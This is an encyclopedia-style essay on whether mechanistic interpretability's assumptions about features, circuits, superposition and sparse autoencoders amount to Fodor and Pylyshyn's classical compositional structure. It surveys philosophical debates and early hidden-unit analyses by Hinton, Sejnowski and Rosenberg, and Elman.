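# Whether mechanistic interpretability presupposes classical compositional structure in neural networks

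## What is classical structure, and what are features and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network works by breaking it into parts. A neural network is a program made of many simple units and the weighted connections between them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. The result is a very large table of numbers with no explanation of what any part does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares finding that explanation to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers hope to recover features, which are meaningful variables inside the network, and circuits, which are groups of components that do a job together.

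Classical cognitive science, an older tradition, also explained intelligence in terms of reusable parts. It took the digital computer as its model and held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger symbols as words combine into sentences. Whether mechanistic interpretability presupposes this view depends on what each field means by a part.

### Classical structure

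The classical picture rests on compositionality, usually stated as the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can therefore understand a sentence that nobody has uttered before. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces the principle through a century of philosophy and linguistics.

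In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built this principle into a claim about the design of minds. They were arguing against connectionism, the movement that modelled the mind with neural networks. Both sides assumed that minds contain representations, inner states that stand for things, but they disagreed about how representations relate to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the only basic relation in a connectionist network is causal, with activity in one node raising or lowering activity in another. Classical theories add structural relations, above all the relation of part to whole.

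Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two claims. The first is that representations have combinatorial structure. Some are atomic and others are complex, and the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts, or constituents, and on how they fit together. The second is that processing is structure-sensitive, which means that operations apply to representations according to their form. For example, a rule that takes any expression of the form P&Q and produces P works on both "A&B" and "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", because both have that form. If both claims are true of a mind, it has what Fodor called a language of thought.

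They illustrate the difference with two machines that both infer A from A&B. The classical machine has a tape. When "A&B" appears on the tape, the machine writes "A", and the inscription "A&B" literally contains a copy of "A". The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A&B" wired to another node labeled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. The inference is the same, but the "A&B" node has no parts. Only its label does, and changing the label wouldn't change the steps the machine goes through.

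Suppose a network represents a cup by switching on a set of properties, among them "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this makes "has a handle" a constituent of the cup representation in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". They argue that the property belongs to a definition of cups, and is no more a part of the representation than "unmarried man" is a part of the word "bachelor". Adding properties that name roles does not supply the missing structure. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but it fits equally well the thought that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. The representation must also include which item goes with which role in which relation, which cognitive scientists call binding.

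Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that minds have classical structure appeals to systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might understand one of these sentences but not the other, since any page can be learned without the rest, but native speakers never have such gaps. The classical explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can think one can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, and bet that any animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. The argument does not depend on the more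 contentious premise that human thought is unbounded.

Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to pose a dilemma for connectionism, which McLaughlin (2009) summarizes in *Systematicity redux*. Connectionism is not an adequate theory of cognitive architecture if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Implementing a language of thought means supplying the machinery underneath it. A VAX, a common computer of the period, is a network of elements passing excitation to one another at the electrical level, but it is an ordinary symbol-processing machine at the level where it handles representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to neural networks in that underlying role. The other options they gave connectionists were to insist that representations are unstructured, to accept structured representations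 but let only association operate on them, or to explain only a limited range of processes, such as statistical inference.

This argument's premise is about human and animal minds. A trained language model might not be systematic, in which case the dilemma would not apply to it. We could still ask whether the model meets the definition.

### Four conditions

For that purpose, it helps to split the account into conditions that can be assessed separately. This division is original to this reference, and later sections compare their evidence with each condition.

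1. A part makes the same contribution to meaning in every context where it occurs.
2. The parts occur whenever the whole occurs. (Philosophers call an actual occurrence of a representation a tokening of it.)
3. Processing responds to how the parts are arranged.
4. Any item can fill any role.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition of constant contribution requires a word to make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression in which it appears, and only insofar as the language is systematic. Idioms are an exception, and they show why constancy matters, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket" when it means "died". Inference depends on constancy too. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

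The most disputed of the four conditions is that the whole must contain its parts. The tape machine meets it, since "A&B" contains "A". Fodor and Brian McLaughlin explicitly stipulated this condition in 1990, in reply to the tensor product, a vector code that multiplies each item's vector by a vector for its role and adds up the results. In 1997 Aydede objected in *Language of Thought* that the stipulation confuses the language of thought hypothesis with one way of realising it. On his view, any system with combinatorial structure and structure-sensitive processing has a language of thought, even if the parts can't be found side by side inside the whole. By contrast, some connectionists, including van Gelder, treated explicit parts as what separates classical systems from their own. So a network that met every condition except this one would be classical for Aydede but not for Fodor, McLaughlin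 or van Gelder.

Sensitivity to arrangement is a causal requirement, meaning that the structure of a system's expressions has to make the system behave as it does. A machine that stored grammatical sentences, but whose behavior didn't depend on their grammar, would not meet this requirement.

Any item of the right type can fill a given role. "John" and "the girl" can trade places around "loves" because both are noun phrases, while "loves" cannot take either place. Russin and colleagues describe a toy case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a language has ten names and ten predicates that combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has learned a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. The two are indistinguishable on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching each speaker a sentence with a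 new name and seeing whether they understood the other predicates applied to that name. In principle one could also look inside the speaker, which is practical with an artificial network.

### Features and superposition

On a given input, each unit in a layer has a numerical level of activity, and the list of these levels is the layer's activation vector. A layer of 512 units yields 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 axes. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions across the units. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction of length one measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

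Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the term is unrelated to the philosophers' "tokening"), and turns each into a vector. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Every layer takes its input from the current vector by a linear operation and adds its output back to that vector. The running total, which is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating this whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single axis of the residual stream to be meaningful, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

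A feature is a property or variable that a network represents, usually by such a direction. The following year Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions w₁, w₂, … and are active to the degrees a₁, a₂, …, then the activation vector is

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Features can be complicated functions of the input, but they combine into the activation vector by simple addition. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks work this way, for many features in its weak form and for all of them in its strong form. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". There is less agreement about what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions and committed to none, but they wrote with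 one in mind, which defines features as the properties that would get their own neurons in a large enough network.

A neuron (a unit in a layer where the individual axes matter) is monosemantic if it stands for one feature. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

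One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A flat plane has two dimensions, so it has room for only two directions at right angles. Put three in it anyway, spaced evenly at 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5, and this is the interference between them. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, a reading along w₁ correctly gives 1, but readings along w₂ and w₃ give −0.5 instead of 0. The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the error completely here. But if features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works well only when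 features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give this equilateral triangle as the best way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions. Spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two can be much smaller than in the plane.

If features are in superposition, no list of neurons will reveal them. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding them. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the reconstruction is

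x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a dictionary direction of length one, b is a constant offset, and fᵢ(x) is the degree to which entry i is active. An encoder computes all these degrees in one step,

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights and bₑ a second offset. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large sample of activation vectors:

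‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the dictionary entries and is weighted by λ. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion sample vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. They call the entries "features". The neutral word is "latents", which leaves open whether an entry corresponds to anything the original network uses.

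### Circuits and interventions

Features are the variables in a mechanistic explanation. A circuit is the mechanism that connects them, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. The simplest examples are inside a single attention head, the unit that moves information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues separate each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines which earlier positions the head takes information from, and the output-value circuit determines how that information affects the prediction. With these two circuits, a head in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers can implement a rule such as "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely next".

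A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about causes, and researchers test it by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to see what the network does without it. Activation patching replaces activity from one run with activity from another. Suppose a model is given "John loves the girl" in one run and "the girl loves John" in a second, and has to name the lover each time. The experimenter repeats the first run but substitutes the output that one attention head produced in the second. If the answer changes from John to the girl, that head's output affects whom the model identifies as the lover. The two sentences differ only in how their words are arranged, so this kind of experiment bears directly on whether processing responds to arrangement.

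## What does mechanistic interpretability assume about how networks are organised?

Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed set of axioms, but its researchers have stated their assumptions several times. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks that do different tasks. They labelled all three speculative, and intended them both as empirical claims about networks and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology,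 while the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one orientation, and Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation in several ways. They generated images to activate a neuron as much as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also worked out from the weights how these neurons use simpler line and curve detectors, then set new weights by hand to implement the same algorithm. The resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This last test is the most convincing, because it shows that the algorithm they described is enough to reproduce most of what the original neurons do.

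Other circuits look more like they assemble objects from parts. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit detects dog heads through two pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and feed later neurons that respond to both orientations. The separate pathways surprised the researchers, because a cruder detector for any jumble of fur, eyes and snout might have worked.

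The wheel detector is in one layer and the car detector is in the next, and the first excites the second through a weighted connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn said this kind of causal relation was the only one connectionist networks had. The circuit builds a whole out of reusable parts, which looks like classical structure, but the wheel detector isn't part of the car detector in the way that a wheel is part of a car. The circuit does respond to how the parts are arranged, since wheels above windows would not excite it in the same way. But that arrangement is fixed in the weights of a single detector, so it gives no reason to expect that the network can put any other pair of things into the same relation.

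Universality matters less to the question, because two networks could share all their features without either having any classical structure. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four families of vision network, but they called their evidence anecdotal and thought that research on circuits could continue even if universality were false.

### From neurons to an imagined network

Neurons with several meanings, which are common in language models, pose a problem for the claim about features. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and researchers cannot consider them one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, keeps the claim by proposing that a trained network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron and no feature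 interferes with another. On this view, neurons have several meanings because the larger network has been compressed, and researchers should try to recover that larger network.

The idea that real models are organised into distinct features is a hypothesis. It was true in the toy experiments because the experimenters chose the features and fed them in as the data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks, but they suspected that two properties were widespread. These were decomposability, which means that people can describe a network's representations in terms of features they can understand independently, and linearity, which means that features are represented as directions (the linear representation hypothesis). They argued that linear representations are efficient, because linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation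 and directions are therefore a natural format for information that later layers have to use. They also gave a practical reason for decomposability, which is that people would otherwise have to hold a whole model in mind to reason about it. This is a good reason to hope that networks are decomposable, but not evidence that they are.

A more recent statement comes from theorists who want a mathematical account of how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Informally, they write, many researchers work from three assumptions:

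1. Networks encode the state of internal computational variables in their activations. These are the features.
2. Successive layers transform and combine the features in structured circuits.
3. Together, the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand to some degree.

These are more modest than the claims in *Zoom In*, since they do not require features to be directions, to be the fundamental units, or to recur in other networks. However, Simon and colleagues also list four core assumptions that they think a theory should make precise and, where necessary, challenge. Linear representability means that features correspond to meaningful directions. Locality means that researchers can trace features and circuits to particular components, and sparsity means that each matters on only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means that complex representations and computations arise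 from simpler, modular mechanisms.

The last of these has a broader meaning here than the classical one Fodor and Pylyshyn gave it. Simon and colleagues' citations for compositionality include a 1990 paper by Paul Smolensky, who devised a vector code called the tensor product representation. Fodor and McLaughlin were replying to that code when they insisted that a classical whole must contain its parts. So a network can be compositional in the interpretability researchers' sense even if its representations lack constituents in Fodor's sense.

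### The strong feature hypothesis

Finding more features that networks represent as directions supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but no number of examples establishes the strong form, which says that networks represent all features this way. In 2024 an interpretability researcher who worked on sparse autoencoders argued that much of the field's practice nonetheless relied on the strong form. He thought it also relied on monosemanticity, the rarely stated assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can state without reference to the rest of the network.

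Monosemanticity and linear representation are logically independent. Suppose a network repeats an internal procedure several times and stores the count along one direction. The count is a variable with a definite job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so somebody who looked only at the texts that activate this direction would struggle to label it. This network would have linear representation without monosemanticity. The reverse would hold if every variable had a clear meaning but the network stored some of them in a more complicated format than a direction.

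If the strong form and monosemanticity both hold, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe the network. The critic called this the strong feature hypothesis. Few researchers defended it explicitly, and he expected some to call it a straw man. His evidence that people held it came mostly from their research practice. They graded dictionaries of directions by how easily a person could label each entry from the inputs that activate it, and some hoped to make models safe by checking every feature. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since researchers may choose a measure for convenience. He also accepted that sparse autoencoders could be useful even if the hypothesis was false.

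He compared the hypothesis with the language of thought and with logical atomism, the early twentieth-century theory of Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein that simple elements of language correspond to simple elements of the world. He also compared it with the symbolic artificial intelligence that preceded deep learning, in which programmers wrote concepts and rules by hand. He argued that more rules would not have made that approach succeed, so a dictionary with tens of millions of entries might fail too.

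The strong feature hypothesis is only partly like a language of thought. Its list of labelled directions resembles a vocabulary, but a language also needs a grammar, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how features combine into a thought about who loves whom. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis in full and still agree with the connectionists against Fodor.

His objections to monosemanticity are stronger. Nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as a simple concept. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". A longer list of concepts also needn't bring more understanding. A network that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but an overly large dictionary may contain nine entries, one for each combination, and so hide how the network works.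 He likened this to the mistake of a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, who gives every number its own name and cannot see that he has lost the number system.

What a dictionary entry means can also depend on how the network uses it. In small language models processing relative clauses, the critic found entries that seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these entries suggested a narrower meaning, so a label based on those texts would have misdescribed what the entries did in the circuit. This bears directly on the classical condition that a part makes the same contribution everywhere, although a few entries in small models are too little evidence to tell how often that condition fails.

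### Regress and tacit knowledge

Explaining a model's ability to recognise Arabic by pointing to an Arabic feature leaves open how that feature becomes active at the right times. It might depend only on the letters of the alphabet or also on grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms. If the explanation is always that some feature understands the concept, it never ends. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of explaining vision by a little man who watches a screen inside the head. In a later review of his own essay, the critic judged that this objection was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that included monosemanticity.

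The regress objection doesn't seem fatal, because a regress stops if each step is simpler than the one before and the last is mechanical. Olah and colleagues explained curve detectors in terms of simpler curve and line detectors, and the connections between them are multiplications and additions that require no understanding. The classical picture can be defended in the same way, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine responds to the form of "A&B" without needing to understand it. The objection defeats a list of labels offered as a full explanation, but it is much weaker against an explanation that also gives the circuits.

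The philosopher Daniel Dennett raises a more serious difficulty in *Styles of Mental Representation*, where he attacks the slogan "no computation without representation", the idea that a system which knows something must contain an explicit representation of it. A chess player working out where a knight can go may well picture the board, but choosing a legal move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. The player might look up an inner statement of the rule, but at some point has to apply it correctly without consulting anything further. A collection of habits or circuits could produce only legal knight moves even though no part of it represented the rule, and Dennett calls such knowledge tacit.

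The critic's example was AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a very deep search led to better positions after A. The program records the choice somewhere, and its network may explicitly represent the strength of some positions. But the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search, and it may not be readable at any one place. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible and can support very strong play, but not that language models have much of it. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls on the network, and the critic himself would have been surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

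Tacit knowledge is a problem for the strong feature hypothesis, because a network may have knowledge that no direction represents. The language of thought hypothesis allows for tacit knowledge. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a classical machine to have explicit symbols, but not explicit rules. Their machine can be built to derive "A" from "A&B" without having that rule written on its tape. In this respect, the strong feature hypothesis requires more explicit representation than classical cognitive science did.

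In his review, the critic wrote that his title should have called the hypothesis wrong, rather than saying it could be wrong. He also thought that the field had largely moved away from it, and that researchers now valued sparse autoencoders more for exploration than for finding a network's true variables. This is one participant's impression of the field, not a survey. He thought it was easier to defend a weaker view, which holds that directions are the main format inside a network but leaves open whether people can interpret them, though he was sceptical of that too.

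### Why decompose a network at all?

The best argument for continuing to look for features is that there may be no other way to understand a network. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that we need to break representations into independent components to escape the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of possible states as dimensions are added. A layer of 100 units that are each either on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to examine. But if each state is a combination of 100 independent features, a researcher only has to learn those 100 features.

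This argument is about what understanding requires, and it leaves open whether a given network meets that requirement. It also uses a much weaker notion of composition than the classical one. Olah borrows an example from neuroscience in which neurons represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a "local" code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code uses only four, because four on-off neurons can form sixteen patterns, but the individual neurons no longer mean anything. The compositional code is the easiest of the three to understand.

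When the compositional network is shown a red circle and a blue square together, the neurons for red, blue, circle and square all switch on, as they would for a blue circle and a red square. In Olah's sense, composition means that features are active together. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that this kind of representation, a set of active properties, has constituent structure. The local code distinguishes the two scenes, but only because it treats each coloured shape as an unstructured unit.

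Olah also argues that composition and superposition trade off against each other. A layer with *m* on-off units can store about *m* features that combine freely, or exponentially many that never occur together. Real networks can do some of both if only a few features are active at a time. Sentence-like structure is still possible under this limit, since a sentence uses very few of the words in a dictionary. But superposition gains its extra capacity by restricting which features occur together, so it does not explain how a network could combine them.

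A network might decompose neatly into concepts that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. They affect a model's behaviour, but no amount of effort or good explanation could make them comprehensible to people. If they are numerous and important, interpretability may be fundamentally limited. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term explanatory optimism for the hope that they are not. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

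Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form necessary for the field to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture and give no arguments that it is true. They also leave the relevant class of complexity undefined, so nobody can test it yet. The conjecture is about what people can understand, and an equation or a geometric shape can be understandable without having a grammar, so someone who accepts it need not expect to find symbols.

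### A method or a claim about networks

Olah and colleagues intended their three claims both as descriptions and as advice, and the advice can be useful even if the descriptions are not always true. A biologist who looks for cells will learn a great deal even if some tissue turns out not to be cellular. Similarly, a researcher can look for features because the search has produced results, without believing that a network consists of them. Simon and colleagues report that the field has recently split along roughly these lines, between an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

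Philosophers disagree about which attitude is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for "ontic" explanations, which refer to things that really exist, rather than explanations that merely help people predict or understand, perhaps through useful fictions. They hold that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs isn't enough. They also argue that there is a single ideal explanation for other explanations to match. Yet they acknowledge that every method relies on theoretical assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear.

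Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists may study an organ, a cell or the channels in a cell's membrane, and none of these is the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues recommend the same pluralism for neural networks, where one way of dividing a model may be best for controlling its outputs and another for explaining how it generalises. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which features a network really has before saying what we want to use them for. This makes it harder to say that a network has classical structure, because Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that minds really are organised this way, not just that it is a convenient way to describe them.

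Williams and colleagues also think that philosophy can clear up an ambiguity in the word "feature", which sometimes refers to something in the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to what the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The distinction matters here because, as the car detector illustrates, a vehicle does not need to have parts that correspond to the parts of the object it represents. Their list of research questions includes how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts, which is very nearly the question that Fodor and the connectionists disagreed about. If researchers still treat that question as open, the field can hardly presuppose the classical answer.

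### The four conditions

The table shows whether each of the field's assumptions would, if true, guarantee each of the conditions for classical structure.

| Assumption | Same contribution everywhere | Parts occur whenever the whole does | Processing responds to arrangement | Any item can fill any role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features are directions that add (strong linear representation) | For the vector, but not for its meaning | Only if a term in a sum counts as a part | No | No |
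| Each feature has one meaning (monosemanticity) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Layers combine features in structured circuits | No | No | No, though some circuits do respond to it | No |
| Complex representations and computations arise from simpler mechanisms (compositionality) | No | No, since a whole can arise from parts without containing them | No | No |
| Locality, sparsity, universality, human-understandable algorithms | No | No | No | No |

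Of the assumptions mechanistic interpretability makes, monosemanticity comes closest to a classical commitment, and it has also attracted the strongest criticism. None of the assumptions guarantees that processing depends on how items are arranged or that items can exchange roles, which are the conditions that explain systematicity.

A network can satisfy all of these assumptions and still lack classical structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example of a non-classical machine shows. Their connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with a connection to a node labelled "A". Each node has one meaning and its own direction, the circuit is very simple, and the algorithm is easy to understand. We could build a huge network of such nodes, make sure that few were active at once, and find the same nodes in every copy. The network would still lack classical structure, because the "A&B" node has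 no parts.

A system can also be classical without meeting the field's assumptions. An ordinary computer stores each letter as a pattern of bits. Most of the bits mean nothing on their own, and adding the patterns for two letters doesn't give a pattern that represents both. A neural network that stored its symbols in a code like this could have a full language of thought, but a researcher looking for monosemantic directions that can be added together would probably miss it.

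## Did early studies of hidden units find symbols?

In the 1980s, researchers were already looking for meaningful variables inside trained networks. Backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error, had made it practical to train networks with hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. An experimenter decides what the input and output units stand for, but training determines what the hidden units do, so researchers had to examine them to find out. These networks had at most a few hundred units, so one person could inspect all of them.

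The activity of hidden units often corresponded to categories that people already had names for, such as vowels, nouns and generations of a family. It was harder to tell whether these categories worked as symbols, or whether the networks used them at all.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to switch on the output unit for everyone who fitted. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. The person units fed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve units, which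 fed a layer of six, which fed the 24 output units.

Hinton worked out what the first hidden units did by reading their weights. Only one person unit was on at a time, so a single weight determined how each person affected a given hidden unit. One of the six hidden units distinguished English people from Italians, and another recorded the branch of the family. A third recorded the person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation. Nobody had given the network any of these properties. None of the six recorded the person's sex, probably because it didn't help predict the answer. The word "aunt" already implies that the answer is a woman, whoever the question is about.

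The two trees contained 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated this from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are weak evidence, but simple association would have done badly on them, because the person in the question had never appeared with the right answer during training. The network must also have used some of the information encoded in its six person units, since information about the person could reach the output only through them.

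These units look like the features that interpretability researchers hope to find. But a classical system uses the same symbol for John whether he hits someone or is hit, whereas Hinton's network had separate units for the person in the question and the person in the answer, so Colin had a different representation in each role. Hinton asked how such a system could connect the John in "John hit Mary" with the John in "Mary divorced John", and suggested a mechanism that would translate each version into a common code. He also thought that role-specific codes made memory retrieval more efficient. Someone filling the gap in "c-ip" needs to search only the words that begin with c, not every word that contains one.

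### NETtalk and cluster analysis

Hidden units were harder to interpret in NETtalk, a network that converted English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it to produce the sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. The standard version had 80 hidden units. The network they analysed got 95% of the sounds right in a list of a thousand common words. A few of its hidden units had an obvious function, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several spelling-to-sound regularities.

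Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked at patterns across the whole hidden layer. For each of 79 letter-sound pairings, such as c with /k/, they averaged the hidden activity over all occurrences, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then grouped the vectors using hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the closest items or groups.

For example, suppose there are two hidden units, and their average activity is (0.9, 0.1) for a, (0.8, 0.3) for e, (0.1, 0.8) for p and (0.2, 0.9) for b. The closest pair, p and b, joins first, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The vowels a and e join next, at 0.22. Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured the distance between two groups by their most distant members, so the two pairs join at about 1.06. Someone looking at the tree will see two branches that join far above the pairs within them, and will label them "vowels"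 and "consonants". The heights matter because the procedure produces a tree from any set of numbers, including random ones.

In NETtalk, the vowels and consonants separated completely. Within the vowels, the next most important division was by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no one could match individual units across networks, but the clustering trees were the same apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the properties that stay constant across networks are in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

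This is good evidence that the grouping was not an accident of one training run, though some grouping was bound to appear. The output units described each sound by how the mouth produces it, so similar sounds required similar outputs, and a hidden layer that produces similar outputs is likely to have similar activity. Averaging also hid any differences among occurrences of the same pairing. *Learning the hidden structure of speech* reports that other speech networks of the period had some hidden units that matched vowels and consonants and others that were sensitive to new and nonstandard features.

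### Elman's networks

The classical theorists were mainly interested in sentences. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. This kind of network copies its hidden activity and feeds it back in with the next word, so each hidden state reflects both the current word and what came before. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 150 units for the copy. Elman trained it on six passes through 10,000 sentences, using a vocabulary of 29 words, each with its own input unit. The next word is rarely certain, so he compared the network's outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine was 0.916, where 1 would mean exactly the right proportions.

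Elman averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs. The verbs divided further by whether they took a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into smaller groups such as humans, animals, food and breakable things. The input contained no information about word class, so these divisions came from the order of words in the sentences.

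These clusters did not necessarily come from learning, however. Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of word. Averaging over contexts would therefore bring the nouns together even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman checked by clustering more than 27,000 hidden states without averaging them. He reported that the tree was the same, and that no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This answers the objection about averages but does not fully separate the effects of learning from those of the network's design. Each word has its own input unit, so the hidden states for one word would have something in common even before training. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much they have in common without learning.

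In another test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", everywhere it could occur. With no further training, the average hidden state for "zog" fell in the same place in the tree as that of "man". He compared this to a person guessing a new word's meaning from its context. But the network had never learned anything about the "zog" input, so its position must have come mostly from the words before it, which is the effect Plate had warned about. Elman's test is also weaker than Evans's test of teaching a speaker a new name, because Elman had frozen the weights, so the network could not store anything about "zog".

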